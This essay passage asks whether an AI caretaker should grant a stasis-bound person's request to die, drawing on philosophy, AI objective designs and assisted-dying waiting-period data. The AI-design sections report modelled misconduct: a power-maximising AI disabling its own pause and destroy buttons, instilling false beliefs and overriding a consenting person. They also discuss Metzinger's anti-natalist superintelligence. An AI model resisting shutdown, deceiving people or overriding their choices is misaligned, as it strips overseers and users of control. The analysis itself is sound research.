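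Burri tests the same intuition with a case she calls Two Lives. A person can die painlessly in her sleep either tonight or seven years from now. Her life will have the same overall value either way, and if she chooses the seven years, she will forget choosing. Most people who have heard the case from Burri say they would strongly prefer the longer life.

Kamm suggests that the nothingness after death may be bad in itself, although something like torture could outweigh it. Burri replies that, however late a person dies, this badness will be infinite if it grows without limit, and will reach or approach its limit if it has one. Either way, an extra seven years would not reduce it.

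The extra years would help if time ended, because a later death would then be followed by less nothingness. But Burri thinks this has implausible consequences. Our ancestors would be worse off than we are simply because they lived earlier, and people would have a reason to postpone having children. In her view, those who choose the longer life are probably applying a rule of thumb that works when the future is uncertain, perhaps along with an instinctive fear of death.

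Burri also considers a defence that compares a longer life with a shorter one moment by moment. If being dead is bad, the longer life might be at least as good at every moment and better at some. She objects that a long life can include periods worse than being dead. Dreamless stasis avoids this objection because it contains no bad periods, but it still faces her other objection, that a badness nobody experiences may not occur at any particular time.

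Even if Kamm is right, her view gives little support to endless stasis. In a passage that Burri quotes, Kamm says it would be better to "put off the time at which our conscious life will be all over". Limbo Man puts off that time because he wakes up again. If Edith never wakes, her conscious life ended when she fell asleep, and storing her for centuries did not delay that end.

Edith, by contrast, may want her life to be over, not just to stop experiencing it. Stasis would then leave her wish unmet, however peacefully she slept. It would be hard for a caretaker to count Limbo Man's wish to put off the end but not her wish to reach it. If it counts neither, stasis does the sleeper no harm and the argument for endless deferral stands.

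Burri's objections to Kamm have less force against Edith's preference, because Edith doesn't have to claim that an unfinished life is bad for everyone. Her preference therefore implies nothing about ancestors or about having children. But she will never feel the frustration of her wish, so it can't be bad for her if only experiences can be good or bad for her. It may still be bad for her if not getting what they want can be bad for people even when they never find out.

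Even a very small loss from waiting would end the wait. If Edith loses 0.01 points for each year she is unfinished and would gain 100 from good news, the caretaker should keep waiting only while the yearly chance of good news is above one in 10,000. The caretaker could ask her before she falls asleep how much being finished matters to her.

### What stasis could cost

Stasis may also become less worthwhile over time, even if it works perfectly. After 1,000 years, Edith may find it hard to rejoin friends who have lived all that time without her. News that would have added 100 points to her life in the first decade might add very little by then. Her future would be more like ordinary wine than EverBetter Wine, and the case for waking her would weaken the longer she slept.

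Storage can also fail. Suppose that good news comes on average once in 1,000 years, that storage fails on average once in 10,000 years, and that neither becomes more or less likely over time. Good news is then ten times as frequent as failure, so the chance that good news comes first is 10/11, or about 91%.

Whether the other 9% counts against waiting depends on what a failure does. If a failure kills Edith without waking her, she ends up where she would have been if the caretaker had granted her request, so she has lost nothing on Burri's scoring. If good news would add 100 points, waiting is still worth about 91. Even if good news came only once in a million years, it would have about a 1% chance of coming before a failure, and waiting would be worth about 1 point.

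This kind of failure means the wait will almost certainly end. If good news never comes, Edith will eventually die when the equipment breaks down, without the caretaker ever deciding to let her die.

A failure that leaves her alive could be far worse. Storage might damage her brain, or someone less kind might replace the caretaker and wake her into a life she cannot leave. Suppose that, measured against dying today, stasis offers a 10% chance of good news worth 100 points and a 1% risk of waking to an inescapable state worth minus 1,000. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points and the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, so the risk cancels the benefit. If she could still choose to die after waking, she could end the bad state quickly and the risk would matter much less.

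Combining the two illustrations shows how much the value of waiting depends on the kind of failure. Suppose storage still fails once in 10,000 years, but each failure now wakes Edith into the state worth minus 1,000. The 91% chance of gaining 100 points adds about 91, and the 9% chance of losing 1,000 subtracts about 91. Waiting is then worth nothing, whereas it was worth 91 points at the same failure rate when failure meant death.

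The caretaker can use these risks to set a less arbitrary stopping rule. It should keep Edith in stasis only while the yearly chance of good news, multiplied by its value, exceeds the yearly chance of a bad waking, multiplied by its harm. But under this rule, a caretaker that made its storage safer would have reason to hold her for longer, and if it removed the risk altogether, it would never have reason to stop.

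## AI systems designed to keep people's options open

A caretaker might put off granting Edith's request without weighing her life, because its designers gave it an objective that discourages irreversible acts. AI researchers first proposed such objectives to stop machines from doing accidental damage.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, describes an early method for keeping options open. It penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been from some baseline. Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this with attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Both methods measure the AI's options rather than anyone else's. In *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", Du and colleagues focus on the person's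 options. They reward an assistant for increasing how much a person's actions can affect the world, without guessing what the person wants. They tested the method with real users, though it could not outperform an assistant that already knew the goal.

The choice of baseline would matter to someone who wants to die. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, every later death counts as damage, even if the AI had no part in it, so the AI has a reason to prevent it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the AI, an AI that cures a patient has a reason to undo the cure, because she would otherwise have died. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. With that baseline, an AI need not prevent deaths it doesn't cause, but granting Edith's request would still count as damage.

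### A measure of human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) makes people's options the AI's whole objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from axioms. In both versions, the AI holds no beliefs about what anyone actually wants, because human goals change and are hard to identify. It considers every goal a person might have and estimates how well they could achieve each one.

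For each possible goal, the AI estimates the chance that the person would attain it, allowing for her mistakes and giving less weight to goals that take longer. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2:

power = log₂(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …)

Each *a* is the discounted chance of attaining one goal. Squaring these chances favours goals that can be attained reliably. With two certain goals, the squares add up to 2, which is 1 bit of power, whereas with four goals that each have a 50% chance, they add up to 1, which is 0 bits. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham prefer 2.

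The AI then combines everyone's power into one score, giving the most weight to those with the least power. In the 2026 version, this score is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−*ξ* × power) over everyone, where *ξ* sets the aversion to inequality. With *ξ* = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the score is only about 0.9, although the total number of bits is the same. Finally, the AI adds up the scores over time, discounting later years and penalising swings in power and uncertainty. It favours actions with higher totals but doesn't always take the highest, as a safeguard against errors in the measure.

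This gives some protection to a person's last choice. With *ξ* = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0, but large enough gains to two others can. Heitzig and Potham proved in 2026 that the protection holds against gains to *k* others if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. By that formula, protecting one person's last choice against gains to eight billion others would require *ξ* to be about 33.

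### Awake, paused and dead

Suppose Edith can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty. She has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, equivalent to three free yes-or-no choices. If she dies, she has zero bits, because she can no longer affect what happens. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make the same point about any state an agent cannot leave, since every action there leads back to it.

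Suppose the caretaker pauses her for 100 years and then wakes her with the same eight outcomes available. If the caretaker discounts her future power at 1% a year, her 3 bits count as about 1.1 bits today (3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰).

That is a simplification, because the 2026 formula discounts each outcome before taking the logarithm. Each of the eight outcomes counts for about 0.37, or 0.13 once squared, and their total is 1.07. The axioms also require every state, including stasis, to count as attaining some possible goal, which adds 1. Edith's power at the start of the pause is therefore log₂ 2.07, or about 1.05 bits. The close agreement between the two methods is a coincidence, since for a 200-year pause the simplified method gives 0.4 bits and the 2026 formula gives 0.2. Both methods rank being awake above being paused, and being paused above being dead.

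An AI with this objective would therefore prefer to keep Edith awake. It would offer stasis only as a concession, for example if she would otherwise die. Christov-Moore and colleagues note that a state can be terminal from the agent's own point of view even if outsiders could restore the agent. Like a dead person, Edith could not affect the world while in stasis, so her whole score would come from what she could do after waking. Stasis would therefore score better than death only if the AI expected someone to wake her.

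### What the AI would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 objective in a small grid world. A simulated person wanted to reach a particular square but was stuck behind a locked door, and the AI did not know which square she wanted. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The experiment shows the objective can produce useful help, but nobody in it could die or give anything up. The 2026 paper relies on proofs and simple models, without learning experiments. Both papers call for independent testing to find out how the approach could fail.

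From these models, Heitzig and Potham predict that the AI would offer people a manageable number of options, follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and share resources fairly evenly. But they also predict that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this increased their combined power.

Such an AI would also make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. A promise could secure the exit that Burri's patient needs. But the 2026 proof shows only that a perfectly optimising AI should commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. If that policy is to refuse a later request to die, the AI would have a reason to promise to refuse.

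Both papers discuss pausing the AI, and neither considers pausing a person. In their model, the AI has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It may disable the pause button too if people depend heavily on the AI or pause it often. In one 2026 simulation, a person's baseline power was 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI left the pause button working only if the chance of the person using the button at each step was below about 1 in 11.

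They also predict that the AI would ask for confirmation before obeying an order, especially if the result is irreversible. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI asks twice in the 2025 model and once in the 2026 model, which also counts the time a successful confirmation takes. The AI eventually obeys, because otherwise the person would never have had the choice.

That result doesn't apply to Edith's request. The model assumes that the AI has already committed to doing either of two things and that neither reduces the person's power more than the other, but both assumptions are false in her case.

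### A person who gives up power

Neither paper discusses human death or a request to die. The closest case is an example in the 2025 appendix, in which the AI can give a person the means to enter a permanent coma. Heitzig and Potham assume that in the coma she can attain only one goal, staying alive, which gives her 0 bits of power. Having the means slightly increases her power while she is awake, because it gives her one more outcome to choose, but using them takes away all the others.

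The AI therefore provides the means only if she is very unlikely to use them. With a baseline of 100 attainable outcomes and a discount of 1% per step, her chance of using them at any step must be below about one in a million. The 2026 paper leaves out the coma and offers only a hypothesis, without formal analysis, that the AI would provide the means of self-harm only to someone who would most probably not use them.

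The implications for Edith are inferred from the coma model, which the table applies to her eight outcomes. Each step is one year, and the assumptions are those most favourable to giving her the option. Stasis is also assumed to leave her with one attainable outcome until she wakes.

| What the AI could make available | Highest yearly chance of use at which it would do so |
|---|---|
| A permanent coma | About 1 in 6,200 |
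| Stasis for 100 years | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Stasis for one year | About 1 in 60 |

Edith has already asked to die, so the chance that she would accept is far above all three limits. The AI would refuse her even a year of stasis unless the alternative was worse, but would freely offer it to people who don't want it. The limit for a permanent coma is also roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of outcomes a person can attain, so the AI would be less willing to let Edith leave a caretaker's world that offered her more.

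Edith's consent makes no direct difference. The combined score depends only on how much power each person has, so giving up power affects it the same way as losing power to a thief. It also doesn't help that Edith has been thinking about her request for decades, because the 2025 version assumes that goals might change at any time and gives every possible goal the same weight at each step.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Myers and colleagues, acknowledges this kind of conflict as the main risk of maximising empowerment, which may work against a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits what else she can do. Death is the extreme case. In an online discussion of empowerment as an objective, Zhao raised the example of someone who wants to die, can't, and feels worse and worse. He concluded that an AI must weigh empowerment against what people want.

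Another problem with the objective is whether it still counts people who have died. Take two people with 3 bits each, whose combined score is 2 when *ξ* = 1. If one dies and the AI keeps counting her at 0 bits, the score falls to about −0.2. If the AI stops counting her, the score rises to 3, so her death counts as an improvement. By the same arithmetic, every birth lowers the score. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics and about who counts as human to arise, but do not settle them. A caretaker built this way would at least have to keep counting the dead.

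### An assistant that learns from what people ask

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gives more weight to the goals a person actually seems to have. This would make the design more like an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In an assistance game, the AI tries to serve a person's real preferences, but it starts out uncertain about them and learns from her behavior. Such an AI would treat Edith's request as evidence about what is good for her.

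How much it should change the assistant's mind depends on how reliable she is. Suppose that granting her request would be 100 points better than refusing if she is right, and 100 points worse if she is wrong. Before she asks, the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that death would be wrong for her. It also thinks that she judges such questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. Once she asks, the chance that she is right rises from 30% to

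(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

The assistant should then defer to her, because granting the request has an expected gain of about 26 points. If she were right only 60% of the time, the result would be 39%, and the assistant should override her. The threshold is 70%, the assistant's initial confidence. When the stakes are equal, the assistant should defer if her judgement is more reliable than its own.

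The confidence the assistant needs changes when the stakes are unequal. If a wrongful death were 300 points worse than refusal, the assistant would need to be more than 75% sure that she was right, so 63% would not be enough.

A superintelligence might start out 99% sure that Edith is wrong, and she would then have to be more than 99% reliable to persuade it. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, since a well-informed assistant would also recognise the cases in which she is right. But it might have the wrong model of her. If it assumes that every pleasant year improves a life, it cannot represent her view that her life is complete, and it will treat each request as another mistake. Heitzig and Potham make a related criticism, that assistance games assume people have a true set of preferences that the AI can identify.

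Asking again can help only if each answer brings new evidence. Suppose Edith is right 60% of the time and her answers are independent. Three requests would raise the chance that she is right to 59%, enough to grant the request when the stakes are equal. But if she gives the same reasons each time, her answers are not independent, and the second and third requests add little.

An uncertain assistant can also postpone the choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends that an AI do more to preserve a person's future options when it is less sure of her preferences. These options include revising her beliefs and values, which is a reason to prefer a conscious wait to stasis, since Edith cannot reconsider anything while unconscious. The wait can end as the assistant becomes more confident about what she wants, because it then has less reason to protect her options from her own choice. Under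 the human-power objective, greater confidence would not reduce this protection, because learning what she wants does not change her score.

### A benevolent AI that thinks we should not exist

A caretaker could also make the opposite mistake. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagined a superintelligence that respects human values and understands ethics better than any human. It finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise and almost never achieve even a neutral balance over their lives, and that relieving suffering matters more than adding happiness. Since "no entity can suffer from its own non-existence", it concludes that non-existence is best for all future conscious beings on Earth. In the scenario, people cannot see this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a drive to go on living whether or not it is good for them.

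Metzinger presents his AI scenario as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and assigns no probability to it. He adds that anti-natalists, who think coming into existence is bad, generally want people to stop having children and do not call for killing anyone. The AI in his scenario might try to persuade humanity to end its own existence peacefully.

Metzinger does not discuss delay, but the case for it applies to his AI too. He accepts that the claim about suffering might be false, and that the AI might be able to make it false by changing human brains so that people's lives become good on balance. Suppose the AI gives this a 5% chance and thinks a good future would be worth 1,000 points. Waiting to find out is then worthwhile under Burri's condition if it causes less than 50 points of suffering and people can still stop having children later.

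Another part of the argument is that a pause in births, unlike extinction, can be reversed for as long as some people are still able to have children. In a world without ageing, they could remain able to indefinitely. An AI that doubted its conclusion could therefore recommend at most a pause, and it would have no reason to hasten anyone's death.

This restraint depends on the AI giving good lives some weight. Metzinger leaves open whether it would give avoiding suffering absolute priority. If it did, no good future could justify the additional suffering that waiting would bring. The AI would then have a reason to delay only if it were uncertain whether avoiding suffering deserves that priority.

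Metzinger's AI might answer that wanting to wait is another case of existence bias, since he says people treat survival as the default whenever they are uncertain. But option value favours ending the wait once its harm exceeds the expected gain, so it does not make survival the default. The AI's objection has more force against stasis, which can remove that harm and so let the AI postpone death for ever. The AI could prevent both suffering and extinction by putting everyone into stasis. But people in stasis could no longer object or point out errors in its reasoning, so an AI that took its own uncertainty seriously would have a reason to leave them awake.

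## Waiting periods in assisted-dying laws

Several countries and states already let some people ask a doctor for help to die, but make them wait before they receive it. They also publish some information about what happens during the wait. Most of these people are dying of a disease, so lawmakers must weigh the caretaker's two errors for people who have very little time left.

### How long the laws make people wait

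Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in effect since 1997, covers adults whom doctors expect to die within six months. A patient makes two verbal requests 15 days apart and a written one in front of two witnesses (Jeanne, 2023). Since 2020, patients who will probably die within 15 days of their first request have been exempt from the wait. Oregon Right to Life, which campaigns against the law, reports that the share of patients with an exemption rose from 20% in 2020 to 29% in 2024. It was 30% in 2025, or 193 of 637 people, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). A 2025 bill would have cut the wait to 48 hours for everyone and let nurse practitioners and physician assistants oversee the process. The state's medical association strongly opposed it, according to the Lund Report, a health news site.

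California's waiting period was also 15 days at first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 380* (2021) cut it to 48 hours from January 2022. A supporter quoted in Disability Rights California's *California will streamline, extend assisted death law under bill signed by Newsom* said the change would spare dying people "needless suffering and unnecessary roadblocks". Under the law, the wait starts when the patient makes a request to a physician, according to Kaiser Permanente's *California End of Life Option Act*.

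Canada sorts applicants into Track 1, for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, and Track 2, for people with a serious and incurable condition who are not close to death. Parliament dropped Track 1's ten-day reflection period in 2021 after practitioners argued that it mostly prolonged suffering. The same reform opened Track 2, for which the Criminal Code requires at least 90 days between the start of the first assessment and the death. The assessors may shorten this if the person is about to lose the capacity to consent. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) describes Track 2's extra safeguards as a way to give assessments enough time and expertise.

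Austria has the longest wait for people who are close to death but not yet in the final phase. An applicant draws up a *Sterbeverfügung*, which the social ministry's guide of the same name defines as a written declaration of a lasting, free and self-determined decision to end one's life. According to a handout by Burkowski, at least 12 weeks must pass between the first medical consultation and the declaration, or two weeks if a doctor confirms that the terminal phase has begun.

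The Australian states use shorter periods. Queensland's Voluntary Assisted Dying Act 2021, as passed, requires nine days between a person's first and final requests, unless two doctors agree that the person will probably die or lose capacity sooner.

| Law | Minimum wait | Who gets a shorter one |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days between verbal requests | Patients likely to die within 15 days |
| California | 48 hours between verbal requests | Nobody |
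| Canada, Track 1 | None since 2021 | – |
| Canada, Track 2 | 90 days from the first assessment | People about to lose capacity |
| Austria | 12 weeks from the first consultation | People in the terminal phase (two weeks) |
| Queensland | 9 days between first and final requests | People likely to die or lose capacity sooner |

Austria's assisted-dying declarations used to lapse after a year, and anyone who still wanted the option had to repeat every step. The Constitutional Court struck down that rule in December 2024 (VfGH, 2024). The justice minister, Sporrer, told the upper house that the court had objected to the demanding renewal procedure, not to the time limit itself.

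The 2026 amendment therefore keeps the one-year limit but makes renewal easier. Each year, one doctor confirms that the person can still decide, still wants to die of their own free will, and is still ill. After five years, the person must start again with two doctors. According to the *Erläuterungen*, the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes to the bill, the period is five years because medical progress is roughly foreseeable over that time, but beyond it the person needs to hear about new treatments.

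### Who withdraws and who dies waiting

Canada publishes the fullest account of what happens after someone requests an assisted death. Health Canada counted 22,535 requests that reached an outcome in 2024. Of these, 16,499 ended in an assisted death, and in 4,017 the person died of another cause. Assessors found 1,327 people ineligible, and 692 withdrew. The total excludes 903 requests that assessors had not yet assigned to a track.

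| Outcome in 2024 | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted death | 15,767 (77.3%) | 732 (59.4%) |
| Death from another cause | 3,643 (17.9%) | 64 (5.2%) |
| Ineligible | 587 (2.9%) | 321 (26.0%) |
| Withdrawn | 402 (2.0%) | 116 (9.4%) |
| Total | 20,399 | 1,233 |

People on Track 2 were almost five times as likely to withdraw as people on Track 1. The 90-day wait may explain some of the difference, but it is impossible to separate its effect using the totals alone, because the tracks differ in other ways. Track 2 applicants are not close to death, so they have more time to try other treatments, and the law requires practitioners to tell them about ways to relieve their suffering and offer them consultations. Track 1 applicants may also die before they have time to reconsider.

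The reasons for withdrawing suggest that other things matter besides the length of the wait. Practitioners could give more than one reason, and the most common, in 315 cases, was that the person had accepted another means of relief, usually medication or health care. In 196 cases, the person decided against an assisted death after learning more about it. In 55 cases, people who mattered to the applicant did not support it, and the applicant may have changed their mind or given in to pressure. Sixty-eight people withdrew immediately before the procedure, so a final check matters however long the wait has been.

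Far more people die before receiving assistance than withdraw their requests, but the process does not appear to have shut out most of those who die. The largest group, 1,661 people, never chose a date, and half of them lived at least 45 days after asking. Health Canada cites research in which approval itself eased seriously ill people's distress and gave them a sense of control, even if they were unsure they would ever use it. Those who never chose a date may have treated approval as a reason to go on for now, much as Burri's patient would treat a secure exit.

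Others ran out of time. Practitioners listed 1,502 people who qualified but died before their scheduled date, 752 who died before both assessments were complete, and 353 who had asked or been referred too late. These categories overlap. Another 107 lost the capacity to consent without having signed a waiver that would have allowed the procedure. Among those found ineligible, 425 could not make decisions about their health when the assessor saw them, but the figures do not include how many could have done so on the day they asked.

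None of this measures regret. A person who withdraws may apply again later, and Health Canada warns that its totals can include the same person more than once. A person who dies of their disease while waiting may have been about to withdraw or desperate for the date to arrive. If a person who goes ahead is making a mistake, nothing afterwards shows it, and the same is true of a person whose request a caretaker grants at once.

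### What happened when lawmakers shortened the wait

The places that shortened their waiting periods should offer better evidence, but their statistics mostly begin too late in the process to include people who changed their minds while waiting. California's *End of Life Option Act Report 2025* (CDPH, 2026) counts 1,798 people who started the process that year, which it defines as making both verbal requests. It therefore leaves out anyone who asked once and changed their mind during the 48-hour wait. Oregon's count begins even later, with people who have received a prescription.

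In Oregon, the median time from first request to death was 39 days among people who died under the law between 1998 and 2023. It fell to 27 days in 2024 and 24 in 2025. Exemptions from the waiting period may explain part of the fall, though patients may also be applying later in their illness. People who receive a prescription don't have to use it. Of the 637 who received one in 2025, the Oregon Health Authority knew of 100 who died without using it, and it did not know what another 179 had done.

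*California (2016-)*, a briefing critical of the state's assisted-dying law, reports that assisted deaths made up 0.36% of all deaths in California in 2024, a share 28.6% higher than in 2022. The 48-hour waiting period was already in force in both years, so the comparison cannot measure its effect.

Canada's abolition of the ten-day period is a slightly better test, because there are figures from before and after the change. Track 1 deaths rose by 36% in 2020, by 32% in 2021, when the period ended, and by 29% in 2022, so growth did not accelerate. But the programme was young and growing fast for many reasons, and a change affecting a few people in every hundred would not be detectable in these totals. Health Canada has also changed how it dates withdrawn requests, which makes it hard to tell whether fewer people reconsidered.

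### A thousand requests

To see what a legislature would need to know, suppose 1,000 terminally ill people qualify for help to die, and doctors would grant every request at once unless the law imposed a 15-day wait.

If 1,000 people requested an assisted death under a 15-day waiting period with no exemptions, Oregon's exemptions suggest that about 303 would die before they could receive one. Canada's Track 1 withdrawal rate suggests that about 20 would change their minds. The other 677 would wait 15 days and then go ahead, for a total of about 10,150 days of waiting.

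Both borrowed rates are rough. Oregon's share leaves out people who died before they could get a prescription, and doctors sometimes predict death sooner than it comes. Canada's Track 1 withdrawals happened without a fixed wait, so some of those 20 people might have reconsidered anyway, and a waiting period might lead others to reconsider.

The verdict then depends on how bad each error is. Let the harm of shutting one person out be 1, and let *W* be the harm of a death that the person would have reconsidered. Suppose each day of waiting costs 0.01. That is low, on the assumption that many people would not have gone ahead immediately even if they could. The 15-day rule does more good than harm if

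20 × *W* > 303 + (677 × 15 × 0.01)

The right side is about 405, so *W* must be above 20. An exemption like Oregon's removes the 303 from the sum, so *W* only has to be above 5. Someone who thinks a premature death is ten times as bad as being shut out should therefore support the wait if it includes the exemption and oppose it otherwise.

Nobody has measured the number of changed minds, which matters as much as the weight. The table repeats the calculation for 5 changed minds, in case most withdrawals would have happened without the rule, and for 94, Canada's Track 2 rate.

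| Changed minds per 1,000 | *W* needed without exemptions | *W* needed with exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 21 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 94 | 4 | 1 |

If the harm assigned to each day of waiting were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the rule with exemptions would need a *W* of about 51 to be worthwhile at 20 changed minds. The two sides in Oregon and California disagree over roughly this trade-off. Supporters of shorter waits think mostly about the days of waiting, and opponents about the people who might have reconsidered.

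California's 48-hour wait is two-fifteenths as long as a 15-day wait. It would provide the same benefit per day of waiting as the 15-day rule with exemptions if about 3 of the 20 changes of mind happened within 48 hours. The shorter wait keeps most of the benefit if second thoughts usually come within a day or two, but almost none if they come after a fortnight of better pain relief.

### When no disease sets a deadline

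Nobody falls ill in Edith's world, so she will not die while she waits. No one there is in the position of the 303 people whom Oregon's rule would shut out, or of the people who lose capacity. A wait of years is therefore possible, and the only objection to it is the burden on the person waiting.

Suppose 1,000 people in her world ask to die and the caretaker makes them all wait ten years. If 20 change their minds and each live another 500 good years, the policy gains 10,000 good years. The other 980 spend a total of 9,800 years waiting. If each of those years is as bad as a gained year is good, the policy has a net gain equivalent to only 200 good years.

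A shorter wait could be better. On the same figures, each extra year adds about 980 person-years of waiting, so it is justified only if about two more people change their minds. If 15 of the 20 changes of mind come in the first three years, the caretaker should probably end the wait then. It could find out by recording when people reconsider. The 500 years are a guess, though, and a caretaker that guessed 50,000 could justify a very long wait.

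Waiting ten pleasant years would do Edith little harm beyond frustrating her wish, but the same wait could be terrible for a person in distress. The Canadian withdrawals suggest that the caretaker should first relieve the distress. A wish to die that persists after effective treatment is much better evidence than one that has only lasted through a waiting period.

Canada's handling of mental illness shows how a delay for people who are not dying can keep being extended. The government meant to open assisted dying in 2023 to people whose only condition is a mental illness. It postponed the change twice, most recently to March 2027, and in October 2026 it announced a bill to suspend the change indefinitely, as Digi24's *Canada suspendă pe termen nedeterminat extinderea accesului la moarte asistată* reported. A parliamentary committee had recommended the suspension and called for fairer access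 to mental health care. There may be good reasons for excluding this group, but for someone who had been waiting for the date since 2023, the repeated delays have amounted to a refusal.

### One long wait or several requests

During a ten-year wait, a caretaker can ask Edith to confirm her request once, at the end, or every year. It can also shorten the interval each time she renews the request, for example from five years to two and a half, then to 15 months, then to seven and a half months. However many times the caretaker halved the interval, the total wait would never exceed ten years, so this schedule could not defer her request indefinitely.

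Suppose that a steady petitioner would confirm her wish 95% of the time, and a wavering one, whose mood varies, would do so half the time. If each answer is independent, these are the chances that the caretaker ends up granting the request:

| Schedule | Steady petitioner | Wavering petitioner |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmation after ten years | 95% | 50% |
| Ten yearly confirmations, all required | 60% | 0.1% |
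| Ten yearly confirmations, at least eight required | 99% | 5% |
| Four confirmations at shrinking intervals, all required | 81% | 6% |

A single long wait does not reliably distinguish steady petitioners from wavering ones, because half of the wavering petitioners happen to want to die on the day it ends. Requiring ten yearly confirmations in a row almost never releases a wavering person, but it turns away four in ten steady people because of a single year of doubt. Allowing two lapses would prevent most of those refusals.

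A person's answers at different times are not independent, which is a problem especially for the shrinking schedule. Its last two confirmations are less than eight months apart, so one bad year could produce both. Its longest gap also comes at the beginning, when the caretaker knows least about the person and distress may be at its worst. If someone is in distress, the caretaker could instead visit every few weeks at first, to offer help rather than to decide the request, and then less often.

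How the caretaker treats hesitation may matter more than the intervals. If Edith has to restart the process after saying "not this year" once, she has a reason to hide her doubts, and the caretaker loses the information it is waiting for. Austria's amendment avoids this by letting a person renew a lapsed declaration with one doctor's confirmation within five years of the original.

The same rule suggests a better way to end the wait than setting a date of death. After ten years, the caretaker could give Edith a standing right to die that she could renew each year and never have to use. Because she could renew it, she would have no reason to use it before it expired. Every few years, the caretaker could tell her what had changed in the world since she first asked, as Austria requires for medicine. If many people in her position resembled the 1,661 Canadians who never chose a date, some would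 keep renewing the right for centuries.

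## Sedation offered to people who ask to die

A waiting period leaves the person awake until the decision. Doctors can instead offer some dying patients unconsciousness through palliative sedation. They deliberately lower the consciousness of a patient with a life-limiting disease because nothing else relieves the suffering. Palliative sedation precedes an estimated 10–18% of deaths among palliative care patients in Europe, according to *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024).

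Most guidance on sedation concerns suffering rather than requests to die, but the two often occur together. *Physicians' experiences and perspectives regarding the use of continuous sedation until death* cites studies in which between 2% and 26% of cancer patients had lost the will to live or wanted to die. For someone who has asked to die, the most important difference between types of sedation is whether doctors plan to wake them. In respite sedation, doctors plan to wake the patient after an agreed time, while in continuous deep sedation until death, they keep the patient unconscious until the patient dies.

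### A rest before the decision

The EAPC, a European body for palliative care, published its first framework on sedation in 2009. Its president, Radbruch, explained in *Recommended framework for the use of sedation in palliative care* (2009) that its expert groups had worked on the subject for more than nine years without agreeing on guidelines. The EAPC therefore offered a framework from which hospitals could write their own guidelines.

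The 2009 text gave special advice on existential distress, which is suffering from meaninglessness, hopelessness or fear of death rather than from the body. If sedation was appropriate at all, doctors were to begin with 6 to 24 hours of temporary sedation and agree beforehand when to reduce it. The EAPC treated this distress differently from pain partly because it can change quickly and people may adapt to it, so doctors find it hard to establish that it is refractory, meaning that no acceptable treatment would relieve it in time. The usual treatments also do little harm, and a patient can feel such distress long before the body is close to failing.

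According to Burri, these are also reasons to wait, because they make good news more likely or more valuable and keep the downsides of waiting small.

*Reframing sedation for existential suffering* (Correa-Morales, Mantilla-Manoslava and Julià-Torras, 2026) illustrates the danger of deciding too soon that suffering is refractory. It gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who gives a patient in acute pain a slow-acting medicine, finds the pain still there the next day, declares it refractory and sedates the patient. Most clinicians would find that unacceptable, and the comparison suggests that they should be as careful with existential suffering.

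The revised framework keeps the advice to try intermittent sedation first, but no longer gives a duration. The first draft proposed 24 to 48 hours, and 77% of the expert panel agreed with it. The second draft dropped the figure, and agreement rose to 83%. The revision also relaxed the safeguard for classifying existential distress as refractory. In 2009, this required repeated assessment by clinicians who had built a relationship with the patient. The new text calls for a comprehensive assessment by palliative care experts, which is easier to arrange but gives clinicians less opportunity to see the distress change.

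Surges and colleagues distinguish respite sedation, which gives a patient a break from a situation that has become too much, from transient sedation, which covers the time until another treatment starts to work. Except in emergencies, they recommend planning to interrupt the sedation whenever possible so that doctors can reassess the situation with the patient. Continuous deep sedation becomes an option when intermittent or light sedation has not relieved the suffering enough.

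### What patients want when they wake

A respite is useful to a caretaker or a cautious doctor if some patients wake and no longer want to die. There is little evidence on how often that happens. Surges and colleagues found that the field still lacks clinical trials and prospective studies, which follow patients from the start of treatment. Most publications concern deep and continuous sedation, and those patients never wake to say whether they still want to die.

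The recommendation to try a respite first therefore rests mainly on expert judgement. Sixty-six experts completed the first round of the revision and 59 completed the second. Most were physicians and most were men. The literature searches covered only work in English. The experts found the advice sensible, but their agreement does not measure how many patients change their minds.

The question would be hard to study because few patients qualify. An older literature review by the EAPC found that doctors very rarely used sedation for existential distress alone, although the practice might have been growing. If a hospice studied 20 such patients and 6 of them woke wanting to go on living, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

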